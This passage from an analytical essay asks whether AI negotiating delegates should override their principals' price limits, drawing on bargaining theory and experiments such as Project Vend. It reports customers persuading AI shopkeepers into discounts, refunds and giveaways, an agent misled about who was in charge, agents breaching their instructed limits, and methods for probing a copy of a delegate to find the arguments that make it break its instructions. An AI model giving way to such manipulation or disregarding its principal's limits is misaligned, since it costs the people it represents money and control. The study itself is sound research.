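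Those consumers had reason to look for a delegate that would be generous to them. A buyer who reads the rules for a seller's delegate is also looking for generosity, which the seller would rather he did not find. If publication has a similar effect in haggling, a published promise never to go below a stated limit would help sellers who used the model, and a published override rule would hurt them.

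### Asking the delegate or practising on a copy

The simplest way to learn about a delegate is to ask it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers' delegates were instructed not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when a seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then based their offers on the disclosed budget, and some delegates paid more than the listed retail price.

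A buyer could also ask the seller's delegate whether it would let the sale fail over $30. A delegate that will follow its instructions can truthfully say yes, but one willing to override them would have to lie to give that answer. If it declines to answer, the buyer may infer that it would override them.

The buyer can also find out by experiment, without risking the loss of the item. If the seller's delegate runs on a model he can also use, he can give a copy of it the instructions she probably gave and bargain with it as often as he likes. Running thousands of trials is practical. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between language models, and a competition it cites ran more than 180,000.

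If the true override rate were 30 per cent, a hundred trials would usually put a counterparty's estimate within about nine percentage points of it. He would need far fewer to decide whether to test the limit. In the one-offer example, testing pays only if the chance of an override is above 25 per cent. A delegate that overrides a quarter of the time would refuse eleven times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so eleven straight refusals would be fairly good evidence that he should pay $180.

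Practice also lets the buyer choose his argument. Suppose he tries ten approaches, and nine produce an override 5 per cent of the time while the tenth does so 40 per cent of the time. He will use the tenth, so a test that averaged all ten would give a rate of 8.5 per cent and make the seller seem safer than she is. At 40 per cent, offering $120 gives him an expected gain of $32, compared with $20 from paying her price, so he makes the low offer. Her expected gain falls from $80 to $8. To stop him from testing, she would have to lower her limit to $168.

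These calculations assume that the real delegate behaves like the copy, even though the buyer has to guess its instructions. Project Deal suggests that the guess need not be exact. In the run that led to real exchanges, delegates for 69 people made 186 deals, and Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, also within the range of chance.

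The delegates could follow instructions. When one participant asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it did. But the choice of model affected prices more than instructions to bargain hard. For the same item, sellers got an average of $2.68 more when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 represented them instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12.

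A buyer should not rely too heavily on this result. A small sample can miss a real effect, and Anthropic notes some tension with Imas and colleagues' finding that prompting strategies matter. "Bargain hard" is also a much vaguer instruction than "accept nothing under $180", so a delegate might treat the two differently.

The seller may not notice if buyers learn to handle her delegate. In Project Deal, participants represented by Haiku got worse prices than those represented by Opus, but participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale.

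### Recognising a model by its bargaining

A buyer who does not know which model he faces may be able to tell from how it bargains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 language models on TERMS-Bench. Each model bargained over a price in the same 1,800 episodes, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. Its counterpart was a program with a hidden reservation price, urgency and temperament. A separate language model phrased the program's decisions but could not change them.

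Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles. For example, some opened with an ambitious price and held it, while others opened the same way and then conceded. No model changed style across the program's six versions, which included a candid one and an adversarial one. Behaviour varied much less between versions than between models.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports similar patterns among models from the same company. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies. A buyer who recognised it would have good reason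 to hold out for a lower price.

However, a counterparty cannot tell from a model's bargaining style whether it will break its limit. Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 bargained firmly when a deal was possible but sometimes went past its own reservation price when none was. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when a deal was possible but kept to its limit otherwise. A buyer who sees the seller's delegate drop from $300 to $190 in two rounds therefore learns little about whether it will accept $179.

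### Arguing a delegate out of its limit

Schelling used the word "casuistry" for arguments about what a commitment requires. A bargainer may need such an argument to excuse his own retreat, but he can also use one to show that his opponent is not really committed or has miscalculated what he committed himself to. If the opponent has committed himself to "productivity", for example, the bargainer can point out that the word is ambiguous, so that the people the opponent answers to can no longer tell whether he has kept his word. Schelling noted that the committed side is worse off if such an argument succeeds.

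He also advised against claiming too much from an opponent's concession. An opponent who is ready to make a moderate concession will make it more easily if he can believe that it fits his earlier position. A bargainer who wants the concession should help him believe this, even though it means not treating the concession as a sign of weakness.

According to Schelling, a convincing commitment usually needs a rationale. A firm commitment to an odd figure such as $2.07½ is hard to believe, but the figure is easier to defend if it follows from a principle such as profit sharing. The seller could strengthen her $180 limit by explaining that a similar item sold for $180 last month, but the buyer can then dispute the comparison. With a rigid delegate, he gains nothing by winning that argument, because $150 is below $180 whatever the reason for the limit.

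If a delegate is willing to override its instructions, the buyer may be able to get the item by persuading it. Before the delegate accepts less than $180, it has to judge whether his offer is final and whether the seller would be better off taking it, and he can influence both judgements. In the earlier example of a possible bluff, the delegate's minimum fell from $160 to $120 when its estimate of the chance that his offer was final rose from 25 to 75 per cent, so a convincing story about a train to catch could save him $40.

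Many delegates, unlike the one in the running example, would have to estimate what the item is worth to the seller, and a buyer could try to lower that estimate. Suppose he persuades the delegate that the dealer, who would really pay $100, now offers only $70. With its usual $20 margin over that price, the delegate will accept $90, which is $10 less than the seller would have got from the dealer. A delegate that kept to the $180 limit would refuse the $90 whatever it believed about the dealer.

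Some of the buyer's arguments may be true. He may have a train to catch, and the dealer may have lowered his price. But the delegate often cannot check, and a buyer who knows which facts would justify an override can make them up.

Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A delegate known for understanding its principal has the same difficulty. Schelling also described trade negotiators whose instructions forbid them even to take notice of goods outside the agreed agenda, which protects them from threats about those goods. A delegate instructed not to discuss the reasons for its limit would have similar protection, but a delegate that is willing to override its limit cannot do its job without considering those reasons.

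### What customers talked a shopkeeper into

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and instructed it to make a profit. The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, could message Claude on Slack, and they talked it into giving out numerous discount codes. Many other people then used those discounts to lower prices Claude had already quoted. Claude also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

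The shopkeeper was just as easy to persuade to end discounts. One employee asked why it offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees when they made up "99%" of its customers. It praised the point and, after further discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer Claude models and added a supervising agent with the title of CEO. The supervisor announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50 per cent. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of items given away halved. But the supervisor refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, both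 of which cost the shop revenue.

So part of the generosity moved from discounts into refunds and credits, much as Schelling's union could hide a wage concession in fringe benefits. A buyer could try the same thing by offering the seller's delegate $180 on condition that the delegate refunds him $60 for a scratch. Adding a second agent does little to prevent this if the same arguments work on both. Anthropic pointed out that the supervisor ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

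Customers could also mislead the shopkeeper about who was in charge. During a vote on what to name the supervisor, one employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had backed the same suggestion. The shopkeeper believed this and, after more prompting, announced that a staff member had been elected the actual CEO. The project's overseers had to step in. A buyer who convinces a delegate that the seller has changed her mind does not need it to override her instructions, because it will think it is following her latest one.

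Anthropic found that requiring the shopkeeper to follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more than the supervisor did. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts, although by then employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Project Vend shows that customers can persuade an AI agent to give money away, but not that the agent believed its principal would approve on reflection. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Some of the sales were also below cost, whereas a sale that overrides a strategic limit leaves the principal better off than no sale. The agent may also have been more generous because its customers worked for the company that had set up the shop.

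Tone alone can also cost a principal money. Zhang and colleagues compared episodes in which the program's messages reflected its real attitude with episodes in which they revealed little. All 13 models did worse in the first kind, even though it gave them more information. Their share of the bargaining range fell by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for nine of them. The researchers concluded that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour brittle. The effect was smaller for all eleven models retested with real products and a public reference price.

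The largest of these losses would be about $6 on the seller's $100 range. A firm $180 limit would cap such losses, since no message could bring the price below it. If the delegate is willing to override that limit, friendly messages could lower the price much further.

### How often AI delegates break their limits

Several experiments have measured how often AI delegates accept terms that their instructions forbid. On TERMS-Bench, seven of the 13 models committed no critical violations in 1,800 episodes. The worst model, Qwen3.6-Plus, committed them in about 37 episodes, or 2.06 per cent. That figure also counts invalid moves and prices outside the permitted range, so the model may have breached its own limit less often.

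In 600 of the episodes, no price suited both sides. The program never accepted a loss, so the model could reach an agreement in these episodes only by breaking its limit. Twelve models reached no agreements, and Qwen3.6-Plus reached one.

*The Automated but Risky Game* tested nine older models on 50 products. Buyers' delegates received budgets from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, and sellers' delegates had instructions not to sell below the wholesale cost. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers and sellers agreed on a quantity and a payment, and had to reject any contract that would lose them money.

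| Experiment | Breach | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Any critical violation | 0% (seven models) | 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Buying over budget | 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Selling below cost | 0.31% (o4-mini) | 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Either side accepting a loss | 0% (three most capable models) | 36.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |

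GPT-4o-mini appears in all three experiments. It had no critical violations on TERMS-Bench and the lowest rate of overspending in the consumer study, but the worst record in the supply-chain study, probably because the limits there were harder to check. A model on TERMS-Bench only has to compare two prices, whereas a buyer in the supply-chain study has to calculate its expected profit when demand is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini made most of its bad contracts as a buyer, and across all the models, 79 per cent of the loss-making contracts involved a buyer paying more than its expected revenue. These look like arithmetic errors, although *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does not rule out failures to follow the instruction.

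Liu found higher breach rates than those on TERMS-Bench, perhaps partly because some of the limits changed during the talks.

Low breach rates on these tests do not show that a delegate would keep to a strategic limit. On TERMS-Bench the limit is the principal's true reservation price, and the models receive it as a hard constraint. In the running example, this is like telling the delegate to accept nothing under $100 and then offering it $90. Both a rigid delegate and an overriding one would refuse, because the seller would be worse off accepting, so even a model that was certain to override a strategic limit could get a perfect score.

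The buyers' budgets in the consumer study are closer to strategic limits. A shopper with a budget below the retail price might be glad to pay a little more, and a delegate could guess this. No model went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, and overspending was worst when budgets were low. But a low budget is also harder to meet, and it may be all that the shopper can afford. We cannot tell from the breach rates alone whether a model deliberately overrode its instructions or lost track of them.

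### Telling the counterparty what to expect

None of these experiments varied what the counterparty knew about the delegate's willingness to override, and no other published experiment appears to have either. The closest is the supply-chain study, in which each agent received two numbers showing how patient it and its counterpart were supposed to be. Each number gave the value of a dollar agreed one round later.

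These numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 71 per cent of the gains if it was patient and the seller was not, and 40 per cent if the roles were reversed. Game theory predicted about 91 and 13 per cent. So the models took advantage of a weakness they knew about, but much less than a perfectly rational opponent would have. Likewise, buyers who knew that a seller's delegate would override its instructions might take less than the full $60. However, an agent that knows it is impatient may concede for that reason alone, so the result does not isolate the counterparty's response.

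*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also compared the patience stated in the prompt with the principal's real cost of delay. When a dollar one round later was really worth 70 cents to the principal, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt put it at 90 cents. The counterpart saw only the prompted figure. This fits Schelling's account of delegates who are tougher than their principals, except that here the toughness came from the prompt rather than the delegate's temperament. The results for buyers were less consistent. At the same real cost of delay, three models did best with an overstated figure, four with an accurate one and two with an understated one.

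Disclosure works only if the counterparty understands it. In the consumer study, weaker buying delegates often kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated a firm minimum, sometimes until they reached the 30-round limit. A seller whose delegate really was firm would gain little by telling such a buyer.

A direct test could match buyers with a mix of rigid and overriding delegates, telling each buyer the true proportion but not which kind he faced. In the one-offer example, buyers told that 10 per cent of delegates override should offer $180, and those told 50 per cent should offer $120. If both groups offered the same amount, the buyers would not be reasoning as the argument against overrides assumes.

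## Whether a principal's own reflection would forbid the override

The argument against overrides depends on the assumption that the seller, on reflection, would want her delegate to accept a final offer of $120. But a seller who reflects well knows that a firm limit earns her $80 and a known override only $20. She may therefore want the delegate to refuse $120, even though refusing loses the sale. A delegate who does what she would endorse on reflection would then hold at $180. The buyer would expect this and pay $180, so her limit would keep its full commitment value.

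The objection depends on whether the seller is approving one deal taken alone (case-level endorsement) or the general rule that produces it (policy-level endorsement). At the case level, she endorses a sale at $120 because it leaves her $20 better off than no sale. At the policy level, she rejects the rule of accepting such offers because buyers who know about it stop paying $180. If policy-level endorsement is what counts, reflection and commitment do not conflict, and a delegate that takes $120 has misjudged what she would endorse.

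### Plans that stop being best

A similar problem arises in public policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, society does better by letting everyone use it.

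A plan like this is time-inconsistent. It is the best plan at the start but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody has learned anything new. Kydland and Prescott showed why with a model of two periods. The best plan for the second period satisfies

(effect of the later policy on the outcome, with earlier decisions fixed) + (effect of the later policy on earlier decisions) × (value of a change in those decisions) = 0.

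A policymaker who makes a new choice in the second period sets only the first term to zero, because people have already made the earlier decisions. The two methods give the same policy only if the later policy does not influence those decisions or the decisions do not matter. In the running example, the earlier decision is the buyer's offer. Once he has offered $120, the seller considers only the $20 she would gain by accepting. Before he makes an offer, she also considers that a buyer who expects her to accept will offer $120 instead of $180.

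Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers with discretion need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted. They also contrasted planning against nature with planning among people who anticipate the plan. The obedience model of Milli and colleagues belongs with planning against nature because it has no counterparty. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem with discretion arises even in a society of identical households. So the seller can face this problem even if her delegate shares her goals completely.

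What she would endorse on reflection may therefore depend on when she reflects. Before the talks she endorses refusing $120, but after the buyer's final offer she may endorse accepting it, even though her values and the facts about the item are the same.

### The toxin puzzle

Even a seller who sees the value of firmness may be unable to intend to refuse. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the billionaire will pay her in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and keep the money.

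She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, and planning to change her mind is not the same as intending to drink. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs, so nobody can intend something merely because having the intention would benefit them.

The seller is in a similar position. Intending to refuse $120 may get her $180, but actually refusing it would cost her $20. A delegate that does only what she has reason to want when $120 is offered has the same difficulty.

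The billionaire's contract forbids the other party from using tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention to drink, or a killer to strike if she doesn't. The seller is bound by no such contract, so she can hire a delegate that is unable to go below $180, and then her own intentions no longer matter. The puzzle affects her only if she relies on a delegate that reconsiders.

*Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) discusses Scott Shapiro's suggestion that a genuine decision is a kind of commitment, because it removes the alternative. If Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar. A seller who had decided on $180 in this sense could not accept $120, but the buyer would have only her word that she had decided.

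### Whether a plan worth adopting is worth carrying out

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that it is rational to drink the toxin. He judges a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the actions it makes possible. Only someone who would drink can form the intention and collect the money.

Under his test, a person should keep a commitment if she expects to end up at least as well off as if she had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither.

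A bargaining limit does not pass Gauthier's test as easily. Gauthier describes two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. The first plans to stop helping because the second needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The second threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the first stops helping regardless, carrying out the threat leaves the second worse off than if he had never made it. So by the test he should not carry it out, and because he knows this in advance, he cannot sincerely make it.

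The seller's limit works like this threat. If the buyer offers $120 despite the limit, the seller gains nothing if she refuses, whereas she would have gained at least $20 had there been no limit. So the best-known defence of drinking the toxin does not support refusing $120 in a single sale.

Gauthier once held that someone who had good reason to make a threat should carry it out if her original reasoning still looks sound. He abandoned this view because, when a threat fails, she learns that making it did not benefit her.

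He still defends threats that belong to a wider policy. For example, a firm might have a policy of retaliating against every competitor that cuts prices. He thinks it should retaliate even when it loses money on that occasion, as long as it is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy. He does not defend an "apocalyptic" threat, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

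McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, blames a principle he calls separability, which requires a person partway through a plan to choose whatever she would choose if she faced the remaining options for the first time. The override rule follows this principle, since the delegate compares $120 with nothing as if the talks had begun there. McClennen argues that people who reason this way cannot cooperate with their future selves and can only manoeuvre around them. One way to do so is to pay an agent to carry out irrevocable written instructions. He considers such precommitment second best because it uses up resources and flexibility that a person who could keep to her plan without it would save.

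McClennen also uses John Rawls's distinction between maxims and practices. A maxim sums up what has usually worked, so people can set it aside whenever the reasons behind it favour something else. People in a practice give up the right to decide each case by the reasons behind it, although they can still debate whether to change the practice. A delegate who overrides "accept nothing under $180" treats it as a maxim, but a seller who endorses the limit as a policy means it as a practice.

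This does not explain why she would keep to it later. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that a person's later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when doing so gives the best outcome for the person as a whole. But in a single sale, it is hard to see what that incentive would be after the buyer has made a final offer of $120.

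Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit denies that this is rational just because taking the drug was.

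Parfit holds that such a plan needs only the disposition, and that the acts it produces are unwelcome side effects. The seller can likewise endorse having a delegate that refuses $120 without endorsing the refusal itself. If Parfit is right, her endorsement of the policy gives her a reason to choose a delegate that does not decide by asking what she would endorse.

### A public series of sales

The objection is most convincing when the seller has a hundred items and every buyer hears about earlier sales. Accepting $120 then costs her more in later sales than it gains her today, so a delegate that counts those losses will refuse without thinking about policies. Parfit allows that Gauthier's argument may work when someone is negotiating a new agreement just as she must keep an old one. This seller is in a similar position because she is always about to face another buyer.

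The two kinds of endorsement conflict at the hundredth sale, when the seller has no later buyers to influence. Considering that sale alone, $120 is still better than nothing. But by Gauthier's test the delegate should refuse, because the seller is far better off than if she had never had the policy. If buyers knew that the delegate would follow this test through the last sale, they would have no final concession to reason back from, and Selten's chain-store argument could not start.

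Parfit would question whether past profits are a reason to lose another $20. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and this once saves his life. One day, just as a rescue party lands, the first threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be absurd for the second to refuse and die because ignoring threats used to benefit him. The seller loses much less on the hundredth sale, but the same point about past benefits applies.

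### A single private sale

Suppose instead that the seller has one item and will never sell another. Nobody will hear about the sale, and the buyer cannot predict what this delegate will do, so he relies on his general impression of delegates.

The buyer's offer does not depend on this delegate's rule, so a rule of accepting $120 in such sales costs the seller nothing and gains her $20 whenever a buyer tests the limit. She endorses both the sale and the rule, so reflecting on the rule gives the delegate no reason to refuse.

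Gauthier's argument does not change this, because he restricts it to situations in which sincerity serves a person better than deception. Here, the limit on the delegate works equally well whether or not the delegate would keep to it.

### A single sale to a buyer who can predict the delegate

Suppose the buyer has practised on a copy of the delegate and knows how it will respond. He then has the same role as the brain scanner in Kavka's puzzle. Before the sale, the seller clearly prefers a delegate that would refuse $120, because such a delegate gets $180 without having to refuse anything.

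Defenders of keeping to plans disagree about whether reflection alone can produce a delegate that would refuse $120. A single failed threat is not worth carrying out under Gauthier's 1994 test, so the delegate would accept $120 and the buyer would offer it. Under his earlier view, the delegate would refuse and so earn $180. McClennen's rejection of separability also seems to favour refusing. Parfit holds that the seller should obtain a delegate that refuses, but that its refusal would still be irrational. If the seller's only instruction is to do what she would reflectively endorse, the delegate has to adopt one of these views, and the buyer has to work out which.

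The buyer may also reflect on which policy to adopt. Gauthier suggests that the rational response to threats may be a policy of resisting them, and that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people. If the buyer had a policy of never paying more than $150 to a seller who set a strategic limit, and both held firm, there would be no sale.

Real buyers also make mistaken predictions. Wapner (2024) analyses the toxin puzzle with a fallible lie detector and reports estimates that current methods are 70 to 80 per cent accurate. To see how accuracy affects the seller, suppose half of all delegates would override and the buyer is equally good at recognising both kinds. He makes one final offer, as before, and pays $180 only if the chance of an override is below 25 per cent.

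| Buyer's accuracy | Chance that a delegate he judges firm would override | Expected gain with a firm delegate | Expected gain with an overriding delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | $0 | $20 |
| 70% | 30% | $0 | $20 |
| 80% | 20% | $64 | $32 |
| 90% | 10% | $72 | $26 |
| 100% | 0% | $80 | $20 |

If the buyer can tell firm delegates from overriding ones with 80 per cent accuracy, a firm delegate earns the seller twice as much as an overriding one. At 70 per cent, even a delegate that looks firm is too likely to give in, so the buyer offers everyone $120 and a firm delegate loses the sale. A seller who knew this would endorse the override as a general policy too. On reflection, she would favour firmness only if the buyer could recognise it well enough.

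### Exceptions that nobody will notice

A seller who thinks about policies has more options than "always refuse" and "always accept". She could prefer a delegate that refuses $120 except when the buyer could not have predicted its decision and nobody will learn of the sale. By her own calculation, this rule is better than always refusing, since each exception gains her $20 and does her no harm.

Parfit quotes Hume's "sensible knave", who observes the general rule but takes advantage of all the exceptions. Parfit adds that a person could gain by breaking some promises secretly and swiftly. This person would do better still if he could stop being trustworthy just long enough to break one.

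The knave is selfish, but kindness can lead to the same behaviour. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes "impartially benevolent free riders", who are motivated by equal concern for everyone. She emphasises that without restraint, some benefits of cooperation and self-control may be unattainable. A delegate that quietly accepts $120 to help the seller, and also leaves the buyer $80 better off, could easily believe it was doing only good.

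The exception is harmless only while buyers do not know about it. Suppose forty of the hundred buyers deal in private, with the same mix of valuations as the rest, and all forty learn of the delegate's rule for private sales. Each then offers $120, so the seller gains 40 × $20 = $800. A firm limit earns her an average of $56 a buyer, so it would have gained her 40 × $56 = $2,240.

If the principal foresaw this, she would drop the exception. But she would have the same reason to restore it wherever she thought buyers did not know the rule. Her delegate would then have to judge how much each buyer knew, which would give buyers something new to argue about. A buyer could promise to tell nobody and claim that he had never dealt with this kind of delegate before, and the delegate might have no way to check.

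### Telling the two kinds of delegate apart

If a principal could resolve to refuse bad offers herself, she would have little reason to hire a delegate who must refuse them. This issue came up on the forum LessWrong after the user gwillen compared two pizza shops. A family-run shop with only meat-lover's pizza left might sell him a slice at the pepperoni price. At a chain, he pays the full price because the employees have no power to haggle.

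One commenter replied that this could not be an equilibrium for agents with a complete and reflectively consistent decision theory. If such an agent benefits from refusing to haggle, it could refuse without employing anyone, and customers should treat its refusal as they would the cashier's.

Another reply in gwillen's thread pointed out that other people's beliefs are what count. Customers can more easily believe that a cashier will not exceed his authority than that an owner will turn down a sale that benefits both of them. An agent that rewrote its own program to refuse would still have to convince others that it had done so. For any program that always refuses, another could refuse in tests, show the same code on request and then accept in real use.

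A policy-level delegate faces this problem even if it is sincere. In a public series of sales, it refuses $120, but so does a case-level delegate that counts the effect on later buyers. Both can explain that the seller benefits from a firm limit. If a buyer in a single sale cannot tell the two kinds apart and thinks that more than a quarter of delegates judge each deal on its own, he offers every delegate $120.

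To distinguish them, he would need to see what a delegate does when the two kinds of endorsement disagree. Useful evidence would include its response to:

- a low final offer in the last sale of a series whose length everyone knows;
- a low final offer in a sale that it had good reason to think would stay private; and
- a test that it cannot distinguish from a real sale to a buyer who has predicted its behaviour.

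Such evidence is hard to collect because refused offers often leave no public record, and a delegate may refuse an offer only because it suspects a test. An auditor could publish a random sample of private negotiations, including failed ones. This would reveal some exceptions and discourage others, since the delegate could no longer count on any sale staying secret.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple, easily understood rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. "Accept nothing under $180" is such a rule, because a single sale at $179 proves a breach. If the rule were "do what the seller would endorse on reflection", even a sale at $120 would not prove a breach, since the delegate could always say that she would have endorsed this one. Kydland and Prescott also suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years,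 which would leave almost no room for discretion. A seller who reflects at the policy level has similar reasons to want a limit that her delegate cannot reconsider during the talks and that the buyer can verify without understanding how the delegate reasons.

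## What rigid limits cost, and which overrides preserve leverage

A limit that the delegate cannot reconsider stays in force even when it is wrong. Suppose the buyer will pay at most $200, but the seller overestimates this and sets her limit at $210. He leaves, and she loses the whole sale. A limit of $190 would have cost her only $10.

Circumstances can also change after she gives the instruction. In the earlier example, seventy of a hundred buyers value the item at $200 and thirty at $150. A firm $180 limit was the right choice because it earned an average of $56 a buyer, compared with $50 for a firm $150 limit. Now suppose the dealer who would have paid $100 goes out of business, leaving her with nothing if an item does not sell. The $180 limit then brings in an average of $126 a buyer, while the $150 limit brings in $150. If the delegate cannot reach her, obeying the old instruction costs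 her $24 a buyer.

She could not have prevented this just by writing more careful instructions. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that the people behind automated negotiators often do not know every event that might matter, and that programming in the ones they do know can take too much work. Even twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations, and each might call for a different limit. A delegate that understands what the seller wants can respond to events she never thought to list.

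### When both sides are bound

Two firm limits can also block a deal. If the seller's delegate cannot go below $180 and the buyer's cannot go above $120, the two sides lose a deal worth $100 to them combined. Either delegate could save the deal by overriding its limit, and both principals would be glad.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes Crawford's (1982) model of this problem. Both sides name a price at the same time, and each then learns how large a penalty it would face for backing down. If the penalty is too large for both, there is no deal. In Dutta's simplest version, the penalty is either zero or so large that a bargainer won't back down.

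Suppose each delegate has a 20 per cent chance of being stuck, and one that is free to move accepts the other side's price. If both give in, they split the difference. The two sides are about to name $150, and the seller considers asking for $160 instead:

| Who is stuck | Chance | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | No sale |
| Only the seller's delegate | 16% | $160 |
| Only the buyer's delegate | 16% | $150 |
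| Neither | 64% | $155 |

Her expected gain rises from $50 to $52.80, so she asks for more, and the buyer has the same reason to offer less. If the chance of being stuck were 60 per cent, the same gamble would end without a sale 36 per cent of the time and her expected gain would fall to about $35, so she would do better to name $150.

Dutta proves that when each side has a less than 50 per cent chance of being unable to back down, every equilibrium carries some risk of stalemate. Crawford likewise found that equilibria without stalemate typically exist when backing down is likely to be expensive. These results weaken the argument that overrides prevent stalemates. Delegates that can usually back down encourage both sides to gamble on extreme prices, and sometimes neither side can then back down. Firm delegates make this gamble riskier, although Dutta shows that equilibria with stalemates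 exist with firm delegates too.

The results depend on what makes people back down. In a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, each side uses a device that either holds it to its demand or forces it to give in, with fixed probabilities. Both sides then demand everything, and stalemate is unavoidable. Dutta doubts that anything would force a bargainer to give in regardless of what the other side does. When the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both sides face the same cost, Dutta finds no stalemates, provided that each side observes the cost almost exactly. A greedy demand then fails because it leaves the other side too little to gain by backing down. If a buyer offers $110 and the seller would gain only $10 by accepting, she will refuse whenever backing down costs her more than $10. Dutta's 2023 model also relies on the idea that a milder demand makes it easier for the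 other side to back down.

Firm limits caused few stalemates in Chlass and Miettinen's experiment, in which pairs divided €12. By the late rounds, pairs wasted almost no money when responders, or both sides, could bind themselves, but they still wasted a significant amount in the ordinary ultimatum game. Most people committed to about half, so their limits were compatible. A seller who insists on $180 is asking for four fifths of the range and cannot expect the same success. Chlass and Miettinen also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders did not change their commitments when they learned that the proposer had made one.

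### An override compared with a lower limit

A seller can foresee some of these losses. If she knows that some buyers value the item at only $150, she can state a lower limit instead of allowing overrides. Suppose a share *h* of buyers value the item at $200 and the rest at $150. A firm $180 limit earns her 80*h* dollars per buyer, a known override earns $20, and a firm $150 limit earns $50 if the low-value buyers will pay their full valuation.

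| Share of high-value buyers (*h*) | Firm $180 limit | Known override | Firm $150 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $20 | $50 |
| 25% | $20 | $20 | $50 |
| 50% | $40 | $20 | $50 |
| 70% | $56 | $20 | $50 |
| 90% | $72 | $20 | $50 |

As in the earlier example, the override beats the $180 limit only when *h* is below 0.25, but the $150 limit beats the override for every value of *h*. If more than 62.5 per cent of buyers are high-value, the seller should keep the $180 limit and accept the lost sales.

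If buyers know the delegate will override the seller's limit and accept $120, the effect on them is the same as if the limit were firmly set at $120. The seller could have announced that limit herself, and would have done so only if no other limit served her better. An override is therefore worth allowing only when it responds to something she could not foresee when she set the limit.

Even then, the override rule sets the wrong floor. When the dealer closes, the seller's true reservation price falls to zero, and the delegate's floor falls with it from $120 to $20. A buyer who knows about the closure will offer $20. The delegate should instead use the limit the seller would have set if she had known about the closure, which is $150 in the example with seventy high-value buyers. A delegate that moved to $150 and held firm would earn her $150 on every sale, because it would be replacing one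 strategic limit with another. The buyer can still try to convince the delegate that something has changed, so the seller needs a way to allow for surprises that does not depend on what he says.

### Triggers that an outsider can check

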